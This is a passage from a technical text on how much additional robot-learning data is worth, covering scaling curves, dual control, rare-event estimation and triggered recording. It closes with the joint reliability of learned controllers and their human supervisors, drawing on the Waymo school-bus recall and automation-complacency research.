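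Amin and colleagues collected their box-assembly data in a factory, where the robots made boxes for real packaging. They also report that their policy made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. In the *SOP* experiments, laundry folding and box assembly ran for more than 36 hours without a decline in performance. These runs show that the policies can work well beyond a short trial, but neither paper gives the number of failures or human interventions. A factory manager would need those numbers, collected over months of ordinary work, to decide how many robots one person can supervise.

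## How much each further example is worth

A fleet in operation adds to its data set every day, but most of the new recordings are similar to the old ones. How much a new example reduces errors depends more on how much it differs from the existing examples than on the size of the data set.

### Why a good controller produces repetitive data

Let $x(t)$ be the cart's offset from the centre line in centimetres and $u(t)$ its steering angle in degrees. Suppose the offset changes according to

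$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + b\,u(t),$$

and the engineers want to learn $a$ and $b$ from the logs. If the controller always applies the same feedback, $u = -kx$, the equation becomes

$$x(t+1) = (a - bk)\,x(t).$$

The log then determines only $a - bk$. If $k = 0.2$ and the offset shrinks to nine tenths of its previous value at every step, the data fit $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, but also $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$, or $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0$, which would mean that the steering has no effect. Even a million more steps like these would not distinguish the models.

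This matters only once a planner uses one of the models to try other steering angles or the engineers change the feedback, because all three models correctly predict the behaviour of the current controller. With $k = 0.4$, the models predict that the offset shrinks to 80, 70 and 90 percent.

Control engineers call data *persistently exciting* if they vary enough in every direction to determine all the unknown numbers. Put the inputs of each step into a vector $\varphi_t = (x(t), u(t))$. The condition is that, for some window length $m$ and some $c > 0$,

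$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+m-1} (v^T\varphi_i)^2 \ge c$$

for every starting time $t$ and every vector $v$ of length 1. Under fixed feedback, $u + kx$ is always zero, so the sum is zero for the direction $(k, 1)$ and the condition fails.

Changing the feedback for a while solves the problem. If the engineers observe a factor of 0.9 with $k = 0.2$ and 0.8 with $k = 0.4$, subtracting the two equations gives $0.2\,b = 0.1$, so $b$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 1. In a fleet that regularly receives new policies, some of this variation happens without a deliberate change.

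Alternatively, the controller can add a small random angle to each command and record it. If other disturbances move the cart by $\sigma_w$ per step and the added angle has a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, the standard error of $b$ after $N$ steps is about $\sigma_w/(\sigma_e\sqrt N)$. With disturbances of 5 mm, the cart's figures are:

| Added steering noise | Steps to learn $b$ to within 10% | Spread of the cart around its path |
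|---|---|---|
| none | never | 11.5 mm |
| 0.1 degree | 10,000 (17 minutes) | 11.5 mm |
| 1 degree | 100 (10 seconds) | 16.2 mm |

A change of a tenth of a degree has almost no effect on the cart's driving, but within 17 minutes it produces enough data to answer a question that could never be answered from the ordinary log.

### Actions that steer and test

Around 1960, the Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the general problem, which he called *dual control*. Every action both moves the machine and produces a measurement, but the best action for the next step may yield little information about how the machine behaves.

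Suppose the cart is 4 cm off centre, $a$ is 1, and the engineers' estimate of $b$ is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A controller that trusts the estimate steers back by 8 degrees. A controller that minimises the expected squared offset after one step takes the uncertainty into account and chooses

$$u = -\frac{m\,x}{m^2 + v},$$

where $m$ is the estimate of $b$ and $v$ its variance. That comes to only 4 degrees. But with half the steering angle, the next reading determines $b$ only half as precisely. The greater the uncertainty, the less the cautious controller steers and the less it learns, so it may stay cautious for a long time. Feldbaum's controller also counts what a better estimate of $b$ would be worth at all later steps, and so it steers harder at the start.

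Computing the best dual action exactly is almost never possible, because the calculation has to account for every possible future reading and action. With ten possible angles and ten possible readings at each of ten steps, there are $10^{20}$ sequences.

In some linear problems, however, small random noise does nearly as well. Suppose the dynamics are linear and the cost grows with the square of the offset and of the steering angle. Noise of variance $s^2$ then adds a cost proportional to $s^2$ at each of $T$ steps. It also reduces the squared error of the estimated dynamics to about $1/(Ts^2)$. Close to the best feedback the cost curve is flat, so the cost per step of using slightly wrong feedback is proportional to that squared error. Leaving out constants, the total extra cost is

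$$Ts^2 + T\cdot\frac{1}{Ts^2} = Ts^2 + \frac{1}{s^2}.$$

This is smallest when $s^2 = 1/\sqrt T$, where it equals $2\sqrt T$. The average extra cost per step therefore goes to zero as runs get longer, and the noise can become weaker the longer the machine operates.

On a real floor, the two numbers that describe the cart vary from place to place, but the argument relies on them being the same everywhere. Jolts of a tenth of a degree in a dry aisle reveal little about how the cart moves in the icy cold store, so someone still has to send it there to collect examples.

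### Scaling curves

A *scaling curve* shows how error falls as the amount of data grows. Many measured curves roughly follow a power law,

$$E(n) = \beta\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. To halve the error, engineers need $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many. With $\alpha = 0.5$ that is four times as many, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ about ten times. One further example removes a share of about $\alpha/n$ of the remaining error. With $\alpha = 0.3$, an example added to 1,000 others removes 0.03 percent of the error, and an example added to 100,000 others removes 0.0003 percent.

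The value of $n$ depends on what the engineers count. Lin and colleagues' *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compared counts of objects, places and demonstrations. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which let them work in many places without moving a robot. The main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad.

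In one experiment, the researchers recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in a single place. In another, they used one object in 32 places, and in a third, they changed both the place and the object each time. They then trained policies on parts of the data and tested them in new places or with new objects. Testers gave up to three points for each step of the task, and the researchers scaled the scores so that a perfect score was 1.

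The gap to a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of training objects, places or object-place pairs. With 8 training objects, the score for unfamiliar objects exceeded 0.8 on both tasks, and with 32 it exceeded 0.9. Unfamiliar places were harder. More demonstrations in the same places helped quickly at first and then hardly at all. When both place and object varied, policies trained on a quarter of the demonstrations did about as well as those trained on all of them. Adding places improved the policy even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the gain came from variety and not just from more data.

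### Why repetition stops helping

Lin and colleagues' policies stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per pair of place and object, whether they were trained on 8, 16 or 32 pairs (about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations in total). A simple model from survey statistics produces the same pattern.

Suppose engineers want to estimate the average effect of a load on the cart's steering. The effect varies between warehouses with a standard deviation of $A$, and between runs in the same warehouse with a standard deviation of $B$. With $K$ runs in each of $M$ warehouses, the expected squared error of the estimate is

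$$\frac{A^2}{M} + \frac{B^2}{MK}.$$

More runs in the same warehouses reduce only the second term. With $A = 1$ and $B = 3$, the results are:

| Warehouses | Runs in each | Total runs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 0.148 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 0.127 |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 0.085 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 0.035 |

Collecting ten times as many runs in the same eight warehouses reduces the squared error by 14 percent, while spreading the original 400 runs over 80 warehouses reduces it by 76 percent. The ratio of the two terms depends on the number of runs per warehouse, $K$, but not on the number of warehouses, $M$, so further runs stop helping much at the same $K$ for any $M$. A policy is more complicated than an average, but it also has to separate what all places have in common from what is peculiar to a few.

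If moving to another warehouse costs as much as $c$ runs, the best number of runs at each warehouse is $(B/A)\sqrt c$, which is 15 when $c = 25$.

Lin and colleagues recommended collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place. They tried this on two new tasks, for which four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In eight unfamiliar places, the robot folded towels successfully in 87.5 percent of runs and unplugged a charger in 90 percent. Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made hardly any difference with 16.

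They also used their power law to predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, or about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per pair. The prediction goes far beyond the 32 pairs they measured, and they left testing it to others. They fitted the curve to six points, too few to estimate how much error would remain with unlimited data. If something that data can't fix, such as a gripper that slips, lowers the score by even 0.02, no number of pairs will bring it to 0.99.

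*Choose What to Manipulate* (February 2026) found signs of such a limit in policies whose input marks the target object with a box. It trained 76 policies to throw away rubbish and fetch drinks, using between 1 and 16 different training objects. A power law fitted well, with exponents of 0.76 and 0.72, so halving the gap took about 2.5 times as many objects, though the true factor could be anywhere from about 2 to 4. But the points curved away from the straight line that a power law makes on logarithmic axes, and the paper concludes that the gains level off. As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on more objects needed fewer demonstrations of each.

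Training several times on the same recordings is an even weaker substitute for variety. *Mind to Hand* (2025) applies a formula from research on language models, in which each additional pass over the data is worth a fraction $1 - e^{-1/R}$ less than the one before. If $R$ were 10, each pass would be worth 9.5 percent less than the last, and unlimited repetition would add about as much as ten new data sets of the same size. The formula closely predicted the measured prediction error. In Cowling's experiment with the ball, extra passes over 12 recordings helped far less than that, perhaps because there is soon nothing left to learn from so small a set.

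### Precision costs more than variety

Lin and colleagues asked whether a robot could work in a new kitchen. A factory robot stays in one place, but it may have to fit a part with a fraction of a millimetre to spare. In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), Xu, Xu and colleagues measured how many more demonstrations a tighter tolerance requires. They trained Diffusion Policies in simulation to insert a peg into a hole, stack two slender blocks and roll a ball to a target. For each tolerance, they fitted a power law to the failure rate.

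| Task | Tolerance | Exponent $\alpha$ | Data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
| Inserting a peg | 5 mm | 0.35 | 7 times |
| Inserting a peg | 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Stacking blocks | 10 mm | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Stacking blocks | 4 mm | 0.06 | about 100,000 times |
| Rolling a ball | 200 mm | 0.50 | 4 times |
| Rolling a ball | 35 mm | 0.07 | about 20,000 times |

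The last column follows from the exponents. Nobody will collect 100,000 times as many demonstrations, so for blocks at that tolerance, more recordings of the same kind are practically useless. The exponent varies between robot learning tasks, and engineers who use one from an easier task can underestimate how many demonstrations they need by several orders of magnitude.

Xu and colleagues propose a second law for the number of demonstrations $N$ needed to reach a fixed success rate at tolerance $P$:

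$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n,$$

with constants $m$, $n$ and $c$. As the tolerance approaches $c$, the required number grows without limit. For the peg, $c$ came out at 2.35 mm. It is not a property of the peg alone, because a camera on the robot's wrist or a better expert lowered it. An engineer whose robot is stuck near this limit should therefore improve the sensors or the demonstrations before recording more of them.

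The first law has stronger evidence than the second. To fit the second, Xu and colleagues read the number of demonstrations needed for each success rate off the first set of curves, sometimes beyond the range of their data, instead of measuring it. The close fit therefore shows mainly that one formula agrees with another. Each data point also comes from a single training run, and averaging the three best evaluations during training somewhat overstates the success rate of a policy chosen in advance.

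### Very large data sets

Companies now train on far more data than any of these experiments used. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from October, describes a blog post by Generalist AI about pretraining on more than 270,000 hours of real robot manipulation. The company reports that prediction error after further training fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data. Models with about a billion parameters eventually stopped improving, while those with seven billion or more continued to improve. When more data stops reducing error, the model may therefore be too small.

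The company measured prediction error, which can fall while a robot's success rate stays the same. *Physical AI* describes controlled scaling studies in robot learning as still rare. The survey also cites a result more relevant to someone with a single task. With a third to a fifth of the task's data, a pretrained model can match a model trained only on that task, and its advantage grows when conditions differ from those in training.

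*Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly describe policies before deployment, or the effect of more computation on a single run, and not robots that keep learning in operation, whose behaviour determines what data they record next. These laws are therefore better guides to the value of an initial set of demonstrations than to the value of data a fleet collects after months of operation.

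### Estimating what is still missing

Engineers can estimate from their own records how often the controller will meet something new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the method during their wartime codebreaking work, and Good published it in 1953. If $N_1$ kinds of situation appear exactly once in $n$ records, the probability that the next record is of a new kind is about

$$\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If 50 kinds of record appear exactly once in a collection of 10,000, the probability that the next record will be of a new kind is about 0.5 percent. This estimate comes from removing each record in turn and checking whether the others include one of the same kind. For 50 of the 10,000 records, they don't.

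The estimate has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{N_1 + 2N_2}/n$, where $N_2$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. If $N_2$ is 25, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points.

The calculation treats the records as independent, so the engineers have to count encounters, not frames. Ten seconds of video contain hundreds of frames of the same fallen box. If the engineers counted frames, almost nothing would appear only once and the estimate would be close to zero. They also have to decide what makes two situations the same kind. If the kinds are as broad as "obstacle in the aisle", new ones will soon stop appearing, but if they are as narrow as "red box 40 cm from the left rack", new ones will keep appearing for years. The estimate applies only while operation stays the same, so it becomes worthless if the carts move to another warehouse.

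Rare kinds also offer an explanation for power-law scaling curves. Suppose the $i$-th most common kind of situation has a probability proportional to $1/i^s$, with $s$ greater than 1, and the controller fails only in kinds that it has never seen. After $n$ records, the engineers have probably met the kinds that are more common than about one in $n$, which are the first $n^{1/s}$ or so. The total probability of the rest is then proportional to

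$$n^{-(1 - 1/s)}.$$

With $s = 2$, the failure rate falls as the inverse square root of the number of records. With $s = 1.5$, halving the failure rate takes eight times as many records, and an exponent of 0.3 corresponds to an $s$ of about 1.43. The common kinds of situation appear early in the data. After that, every tenfold increase in data adds situations so rare that learning any one of them hardly changes the total failure rate. Real controllers also fail in familiar situations and sometimes handle new ones, so this model can explain only part of a measured curve.

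### Saving the right ten seconds

A vehicle with several cameras records more than it can cheaply send to its developers, and nearly all of it is ordinary driving. *Triggered recording* saves only selected moments:

1. The vehicle keeps the last half minute of sensor data in memory and continually overwrites it.
2. A program checks for certain events, such as hard braking, a takeover or a particular object in the image. It can also run a new version of the controller in the background, without letting it steer, and check where its actions differ from those of the current one.
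3. When such an event occurs, the vehicle saves the seconds before and after it and uploads them.
4. People or other programs sort the recordings and label those worth training on.

Suppose a dangerous situation occurs in one of every 100,000 ten-second stretches. The trigger detects 80 percent of these situations and wrongly fires in one of every 1,000 ordinary stretches. In a million stretches, the vehicle then records eight of the ten dangerous situations and about 1,000 false alarms. This raises the share of useful recordings from 0.001 percent to 0.8 percent, and one person can review them all in a few days.

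The saved recordings no longer show how often each situation occurs. A controller trained on them alone would overestimate how often emergencies occur and might brake for shadows. Developers therefore also save a small random sample of ordinary driving and use it to restore the proportions. They need the same sample for the Good–Turing estimate.

A trigger also catches only the kinds of events its designers anticipated. A trigger based on braking misses hazards the controller doesn't detect, and one based on disagreement between old and new versions misses mistakes they share. Takeovers can reveal such cases, but a less attentive supervisor takes over less often.

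### Making rare situations happen

If waiting takes too long, engineers can produce the situation in a simulator or stage it. Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024), in *IntervenGen*, showed how far a few human corrections can go in simulation. Their robot worked with faulty position readings and might, for example, try to fit a nut onto a peg that was really 4 cm away. A person corrected 10 such runs, and the system expanded them as follows:

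1. It moves the peg to a new place and adds a new error to the reading.
2. The policy acts on the false reading until the nut hits something.
3. The system picks one of the human corrections and shifts its movements so that they have the same position relative to the new peg.
4. The simulated robot carries out the shifted correction.
5. If the robot then completes the task, the system keeps the correction as a training example. Otherwise it discards the run.

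The 10 corrections became 1,000. A policy trained on them outperformed one trained on 100 human corrections by 24 percent, and its data took 12 percent as long to collect. Because the policy makes the mistakes itself, the examples cover its actual errors, as in DAgger.

The method adapts existing corrections to new situations but doesn't produce new kinds of correction. If none of the ten original corrections shows how to free a jammed nut, none of the thousand generated from them will either. The method also requires the exact positions of the objects during data collection, which are always available in a simulator but often not in a real workplace. The robot must also be able to detect its error, for example with a force sensor, or the policy will have nothing to base the correction on.

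Staging a situation on a real machine requires no simulator, but the examples vary only as much as the organisers vary them. Warehouse staff can wet the floor and send a cart over it 50 times in an afternoon, but if they always pour the water in the same corner, the 50 runs are worth closer to one example than to 50.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. US law generally forbids this because children may be crossing. The case shows how hard it can be to tell whether more examples would help.

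Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, on 10 December. The cars' software included features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. In August, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it sometimes classified cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and they drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of no collisions. In November, before filing the report, Waymo had installed a fix that gave priority to staying stopped.

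On this account, the error came from a rule that worked badly with a new prediction method, not from a shortage of recorded buses. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo said that its cars met thousands of buses every week.

The violations continued after the update, and Waymo turned to staged tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the school district in Austin, Texas, offered its parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for four hours of tests. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo also said it had met the district in December to review the collection of data on various light patterns and conditions. The district's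 transport director said that two or three more violations followed the tests. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations.

Staged tests work well for differences that people already know about, such as the arrangement of lights on each make of bus, but they are a poor way to find an unknown combination of conditions that rarely occurs. If a car fails in one of every 1,000 encounters, 200 staged approaches have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one failure to learn from.

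One of the January violations had another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency, describes a car that stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote employee a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. More recordings of buses don't prevent such an error. If the engineers had used the employee's answer as a training label, the car would have learned the wrong response.

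In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had been adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The staged recordings and later software changes may both have contributed to that, but the published accounts do not separate their effects.

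### Choosing what to collect next

Engineers with a limited budget have to divide it between common and rare situations. Suppose situation $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of operation, an error in it does harm $h_i$, and its error rate falls as $n_i^{-\alpha}$ with the number of examples $n_i$. Total harm is smallest when one further example would reduce it equally in every situation, which happens when

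$$n_i \propto (p_i h_i)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

Deliberately collecting examples of rare conditions helps most when errors in those conditions are especially harmful. Suppose the cart spends 99 percent of its time in level aisles and 1 percent on a ramp, $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the engineers can make 10,000 recordings. If errors do equal harm in both places, the best split includes 283 recordings from the ramp instead of the 100 that ordinary operation would produce, and total harm falls by only half a percent. If an error on the ramp does 50 times as much harm, the best number is about 3,700, and total harm falls by 39 percent.

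The formula requires a scaling curve for each situation, and these curves can differ as much as those for the tasks in Xu and colleagues' experiments. *Teach and Grow* cites work on "factored scaling curves", which are used to estimate which features of the surroundings most need more data.

In *active selection*, a program uses the current model to pick each new example. In the most favourable cases, this changes the rate of learning as well as the starting point. Suppose a new floor coating begins somewhere along a 10 m aisle, and a test at any spot shows whether that spot is coated. Evenly spaced tests need about 1,000 spots to locate the edge to within a centimetre. If engineers always test the middle of the stretch that could still contain the edge, they need ten. This method requires a single edge and tests that are never wrong, and a policy with camera input doesn't meet those conditions.

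For harder problems, the usual rule is to pick the examples about which the model is most uncertain. A well-known weakness is that, if the uncertainty estimate doesn't separate noise from missing knowledge, the rule keeps selecting measurements at the spot where the position sensor jitters. It can also favour abnormal recordings, such as those from a camera with a cracked lens. A person who glances through the selection will catch many of these.

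### Leaving examples out

*Data curation* means choosing which recordings to train on and how much weight to give each. Engineers can often leave recordings out without making the controller worse, for several reasons. The arm learned something harmful from the idle frames in Cowling's recordings. The runs that Sirius could discard contained few corrections and mostly repeated what the policy already did, and many of Lin and colleagues' demonstrations came from places that were already well covered. A rule that removes only near-duplicates would have thinned out these runs and demonstrations but probably kept enough idle frames to cause trouble.

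Instead of deleting recordings, a system can train on them less often. The *SOP* system sets the share of new fleet data in each task's training examples to

$$\omega = \frac{e^{\kappa \ell_{\text{new}}}}{e^{\kappa \ell_{\text{new}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{old}}}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are the policy's average losses on new and old data over the last 200 training steps, and $\kappa$ is a number above 1 that favours new data. With $\kappa = 2$ and both losses at 0.5, new data make up 62 percent. As the policy masters them and their loss falls to 0.1, their share drops to 43 percent.

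The formula in *SOP* gives new recordings their minimum share of 20 percent only if the old data's loss is about 1.4 more than $\kappa$ times the new data's loss. While the losses stay below 1, new recordings make up more than a quarter of the training examples, however repetitive they are. High loss can come from an unfamiliar situation or from an operator's mistake, and a system that trains more on whatever it predicts badly will give extra weight to both.

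## The reliability of the controller and its human supervisor together

When a person supervises a learned controller, the controller's errors do harm only if the supervisor fails to stop them. More training data makes errors rarer, which should make the controller and supervisor more reliable together. But a supervisor who rarely sees errors may get worse at catching them, and errors that nobody catches add no corrections to the data set.

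### Joint failures

The *miss rate* is the share of controller errors that the supervisor fails to catch in time. The supervisor may not see the error, may react too late, or may take over and fail to recover. If the controller makes $E$ errors per 100 hours and the supervisor misses a share $m$ of them, the number of *joint failures* per 100 hours is

$$F = E\,m.$$

*Joint reliability* is how often the controller and supervisor together operate without such a failure. If failures occur at random and independently, the chance of operating for 100 hours without one is $\exp(-F)$.

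Suppose the warehouse retrains the cart's controller twice, and each time the number of errors falls to a tenth. With invented miss rates, the figures per 100 hours are:

| Controller | Errors | Miss rate | Joint failures | Chance of no failure | Corrections recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 82% | 9.8 |
| Second | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 74% | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 90% | 0 |

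The second controller makes a tenth as many errors as the first, but joint failures rise by half because the supervisor's miss rate grows fifteenfold. Joint failures would have fallen if the miss rate had grown less than tenfold, to below 20 percent. The supervisor catches none of the third controller's errors, but the cart still fails less often than with the first controller.

The formula leaves out failures that the supervisor causes, for example by swerving around a harmless shadow and hitting a rack. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) points out that safety analysis traditionally includes the operator only as a protection against the machine's hazards, although people fail too. If needless takeovers cause 0.05 failures per 100 hours, the third controller fails 0.15 times in that time with a supervisor and 0.1 times without one.

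Multiplying the controller's error count by the supervisor's miss rate gives the exact number of joint failures if engineers measure the miss rate on the same errors that they count. The result can be badly wrong if they use a miss rate averaged over operating hours. Suppose the cart spends 90 of every 100 hours in good light. In those hours the controller makes 4.5 errors, and the supervisor misses 1 percent of them. In the other 10 hours the cart works in a dim corner, where the controller makes 5.5 errors and the supervisor misses 11 percent. The supervisor's average miss rate over the 100 hours is 2 percent, and multiplying it by the 10 errors gives 0.2 joint failures. The true number is 0.65, because poor light affects both the camera and the supervisor.

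Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies the same multiplication to laboratory safety. If a researcher spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70 percent, together they miss only 6 percent. This projection assumes that the two miss hazards independently. If the assistant missed every hazard that the researcher missed, together they would miss 20 percent. Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, such as when people accept wrong AI output without question, but expects little correlation when the AI only gives advice. A robot's controller, however, does the work while its supervisor checks it, and the check becomes less independent as the supervisor relies more on the controller.

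### What missed errors do to the data

Between the first and second controllers, errors fall by a factor of 10 and recorded corrections by a factor of 14. Collecting 100 corrections takes about 1,000 hours with the first controller and 14,300 with the second. Most of the increase comes from the second controller making fewer errors. If the supervisor still caught 98 percent of them, collecting 100 corrections would take 10,200 hours, and the supervisor's inattention adds the other 4,100.

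The log also becomes less trustworthy. It contains one unmarked error for every 49 corrections with the first controller, and three unmarked errors for every seven corrections with the second. IWR and Sirius would treat these errors as acceptable actions.

Supervisors miss some kinds of errors more often than others. Suppose the first controller makes nine conspicuous errors per 100 hours, such as steering at a rack, and one inconspicuous error, such as scraping the rack on the side away from the driver. The supervisor misses 1 percent of the conspicuous errors and half of the inconspicuous ones, or 5.9 percent overall. Retraining on the corrections removes 90 percent of the conspicuous errors but only half of the inconspicuous ones. The overall miss rate then rises to 18.5 percent, although the supervisor is as attentive as before, while joint failures fall from 0.59 to 0.26 per 100 hours.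 A higher miss rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the supervisor has become less attentive or that joint failures have become more frequent.

### Does the miss rate rise as errors become rare?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a classic argument about human supervision of automated systems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with chemical plants and similar processes but includes examples from aircraft cockpits. She points out that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. She cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

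Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good controller can also hide a developing fault. If one of the cart's wheels begins to drag, the controller steers to compensate, and the cart stays on the centre line until the steering reaches its limit. Bainbridge concludes that an automatic alarm must monitor for rare faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

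Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how people supervise an automatic monitor. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

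This supports only part of the premise, because the reported contrast is between constant and changing reliability, not between frequent and rare errors. A controller that improves from one update to the next but behaves the same way for weeks in between resembles the constant condition, whatever its error rate. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of reliability, when monitoring was their only task, so divided attention mattered in this experiment. However, half-hour sessions can't show how well someone watches a cart for a whole shift.

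A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), reports that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also covers automation bias, which leads people to follow a decision aid's wrong advice and to overlook problems the aid fails to flag.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments to examine how performance changes as a machine takes over more of a task. A higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. The degree of automation is separate from its reliability, since a cart whose controller does all the steering has the same degree of automation whether it makes ten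 errors in 100 hours or one. The meta-analysis therefore supports the concern about putting a person in the supervisor's role, but it does not show how the supervisor's miss rate changes with the controller's error rate.

Its relevance to real workplaces is also disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in complex systems. They argue that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind, so a result from a desktop simulation may not apply to a control room.

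Even a supervisor whose attention never lapses has a reason to miss more errors as they become rarer. *Signal detection theory*, which Wang and Pinto describe as one of the most successful quantitative theories of human performance, separates how well people can tell a signal from noise from how ready they are to report one. Suppose the cart's movements give its supervisor an impression of danger that varies with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 in normal driving and $d = 3$ during an error. If a missed error costs as much as 100 needless takeovers, and errors make up a share $p$ of all the moments that the supervisor judges, the best threshold for taking over is

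$$c = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{100\,p}.$$

| Share of moments with an error | Best threshold | Share of errors missed | Missed errors per 10,000 moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.26 | 4% | 8.2 |
| 0.2% | 2.04 | 17% | 3.4 |
| 0.02% | 2.80 | 42% | 0.8 |

When errors are rare, most moments that look alarming are harmless, so it makes sense for the supervisor to wait for stronger evidence. The miss rate rises about tenfold across the table, but the number of missed errors falls by about the same factor. In this model, raising the threshold sensibly does not make joint failures more frequent. The increase in joint failures with the warehouse's second controller would need another cause, such as a supervisor who looks away.

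The premise is plausible because there is good evidence that people supervise badly when little happens or when they have other work. But none of these studies measured the miss rate of the same supervisors while a learned controller improved tenfold. The 30 percent in the worked example could be much too high or too low, and whether joint failures rise or fall depends on it.

### Sirius and its operators

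In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu and colleagues claim that a robot and its supervisor can work reliably from the first deployment. They report that the two together completed 100 percent of the tasks while the robot's policy was still learning.

At least in simulation, the evidence is limited more by the number of operators than by the number of runs. The nut task accumulated more than 3,000 recorded runs over three rounds. If none of them failed, the true failure rate under those conditions was probably below 0.1 percent. But only one operator supervised each task, and more runs with the same person would not show how much people differ, as with the warehouses in the previous section.

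Sirius also began with a poor policy, so the operator had plenty to do. Its first rounds resemble the case of the first controller in the worked example, with many errors and an alert supervisor. By the third round, the gear-insertion robot needed very little help, but the experiment ended before the operator had spent weeks watching a robot that almost always succeeds, which is when Bainbridge would expect supervision to fail. The result shows that close supervision can make up for a weak controller, but not whether the same person would still catch the last few errors of a strong one.

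### Supervised driving and remote help

On the road, the supervisor often has only seconds to react. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system had detected her but never correctly predicted her path. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to catch such errors, but the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors. The controller and its supervisor both failed in this case, though one crash isn't enough to estimate a miss rate.

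Findings on ordinary drivers are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often while the system was on. A driver who looks away may miss an error, but the miss rate also depends on whether an error happens at that moment and how quickly the driver looks back.

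*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*. People took longer to resume control when they were doing several things at once or felt no time pressure. The review also describes a laboratory experiment in which people who were much less capable than the automation felt that they contributed too little, which may have led them to intervene more often than necessary. A cart supervisor who behaved like this would fill the data set with corrections of actions that were already right.

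Remote operation adds another difficulty, because the person sees only what the machine transmits. In the school bus incident of 12 January 2026, the Waymo car correctly stopped, then drove on after a remote employee gave it a wrong answer. The formula $E\,m$ leaves out this kind of failure, because the person made the error.

### Lost practice

A supervisor who notices an error must still be able to correct it. If the supervisor notices a share $a$ of errors and recovers from a share $b$ of those, the miss rate is

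$$m = 1 - a\,b.$$

A supervisor who notices 90 percent of the controller's errors and recovers from 95 percent of those fails to correct 14.5 percent of all errors. If the recovery rate drops to 80 percent after a year without practice, the share left uncorrected nearly doubles to 28 percent, even if the supervisor still notices 90 percent of errors.

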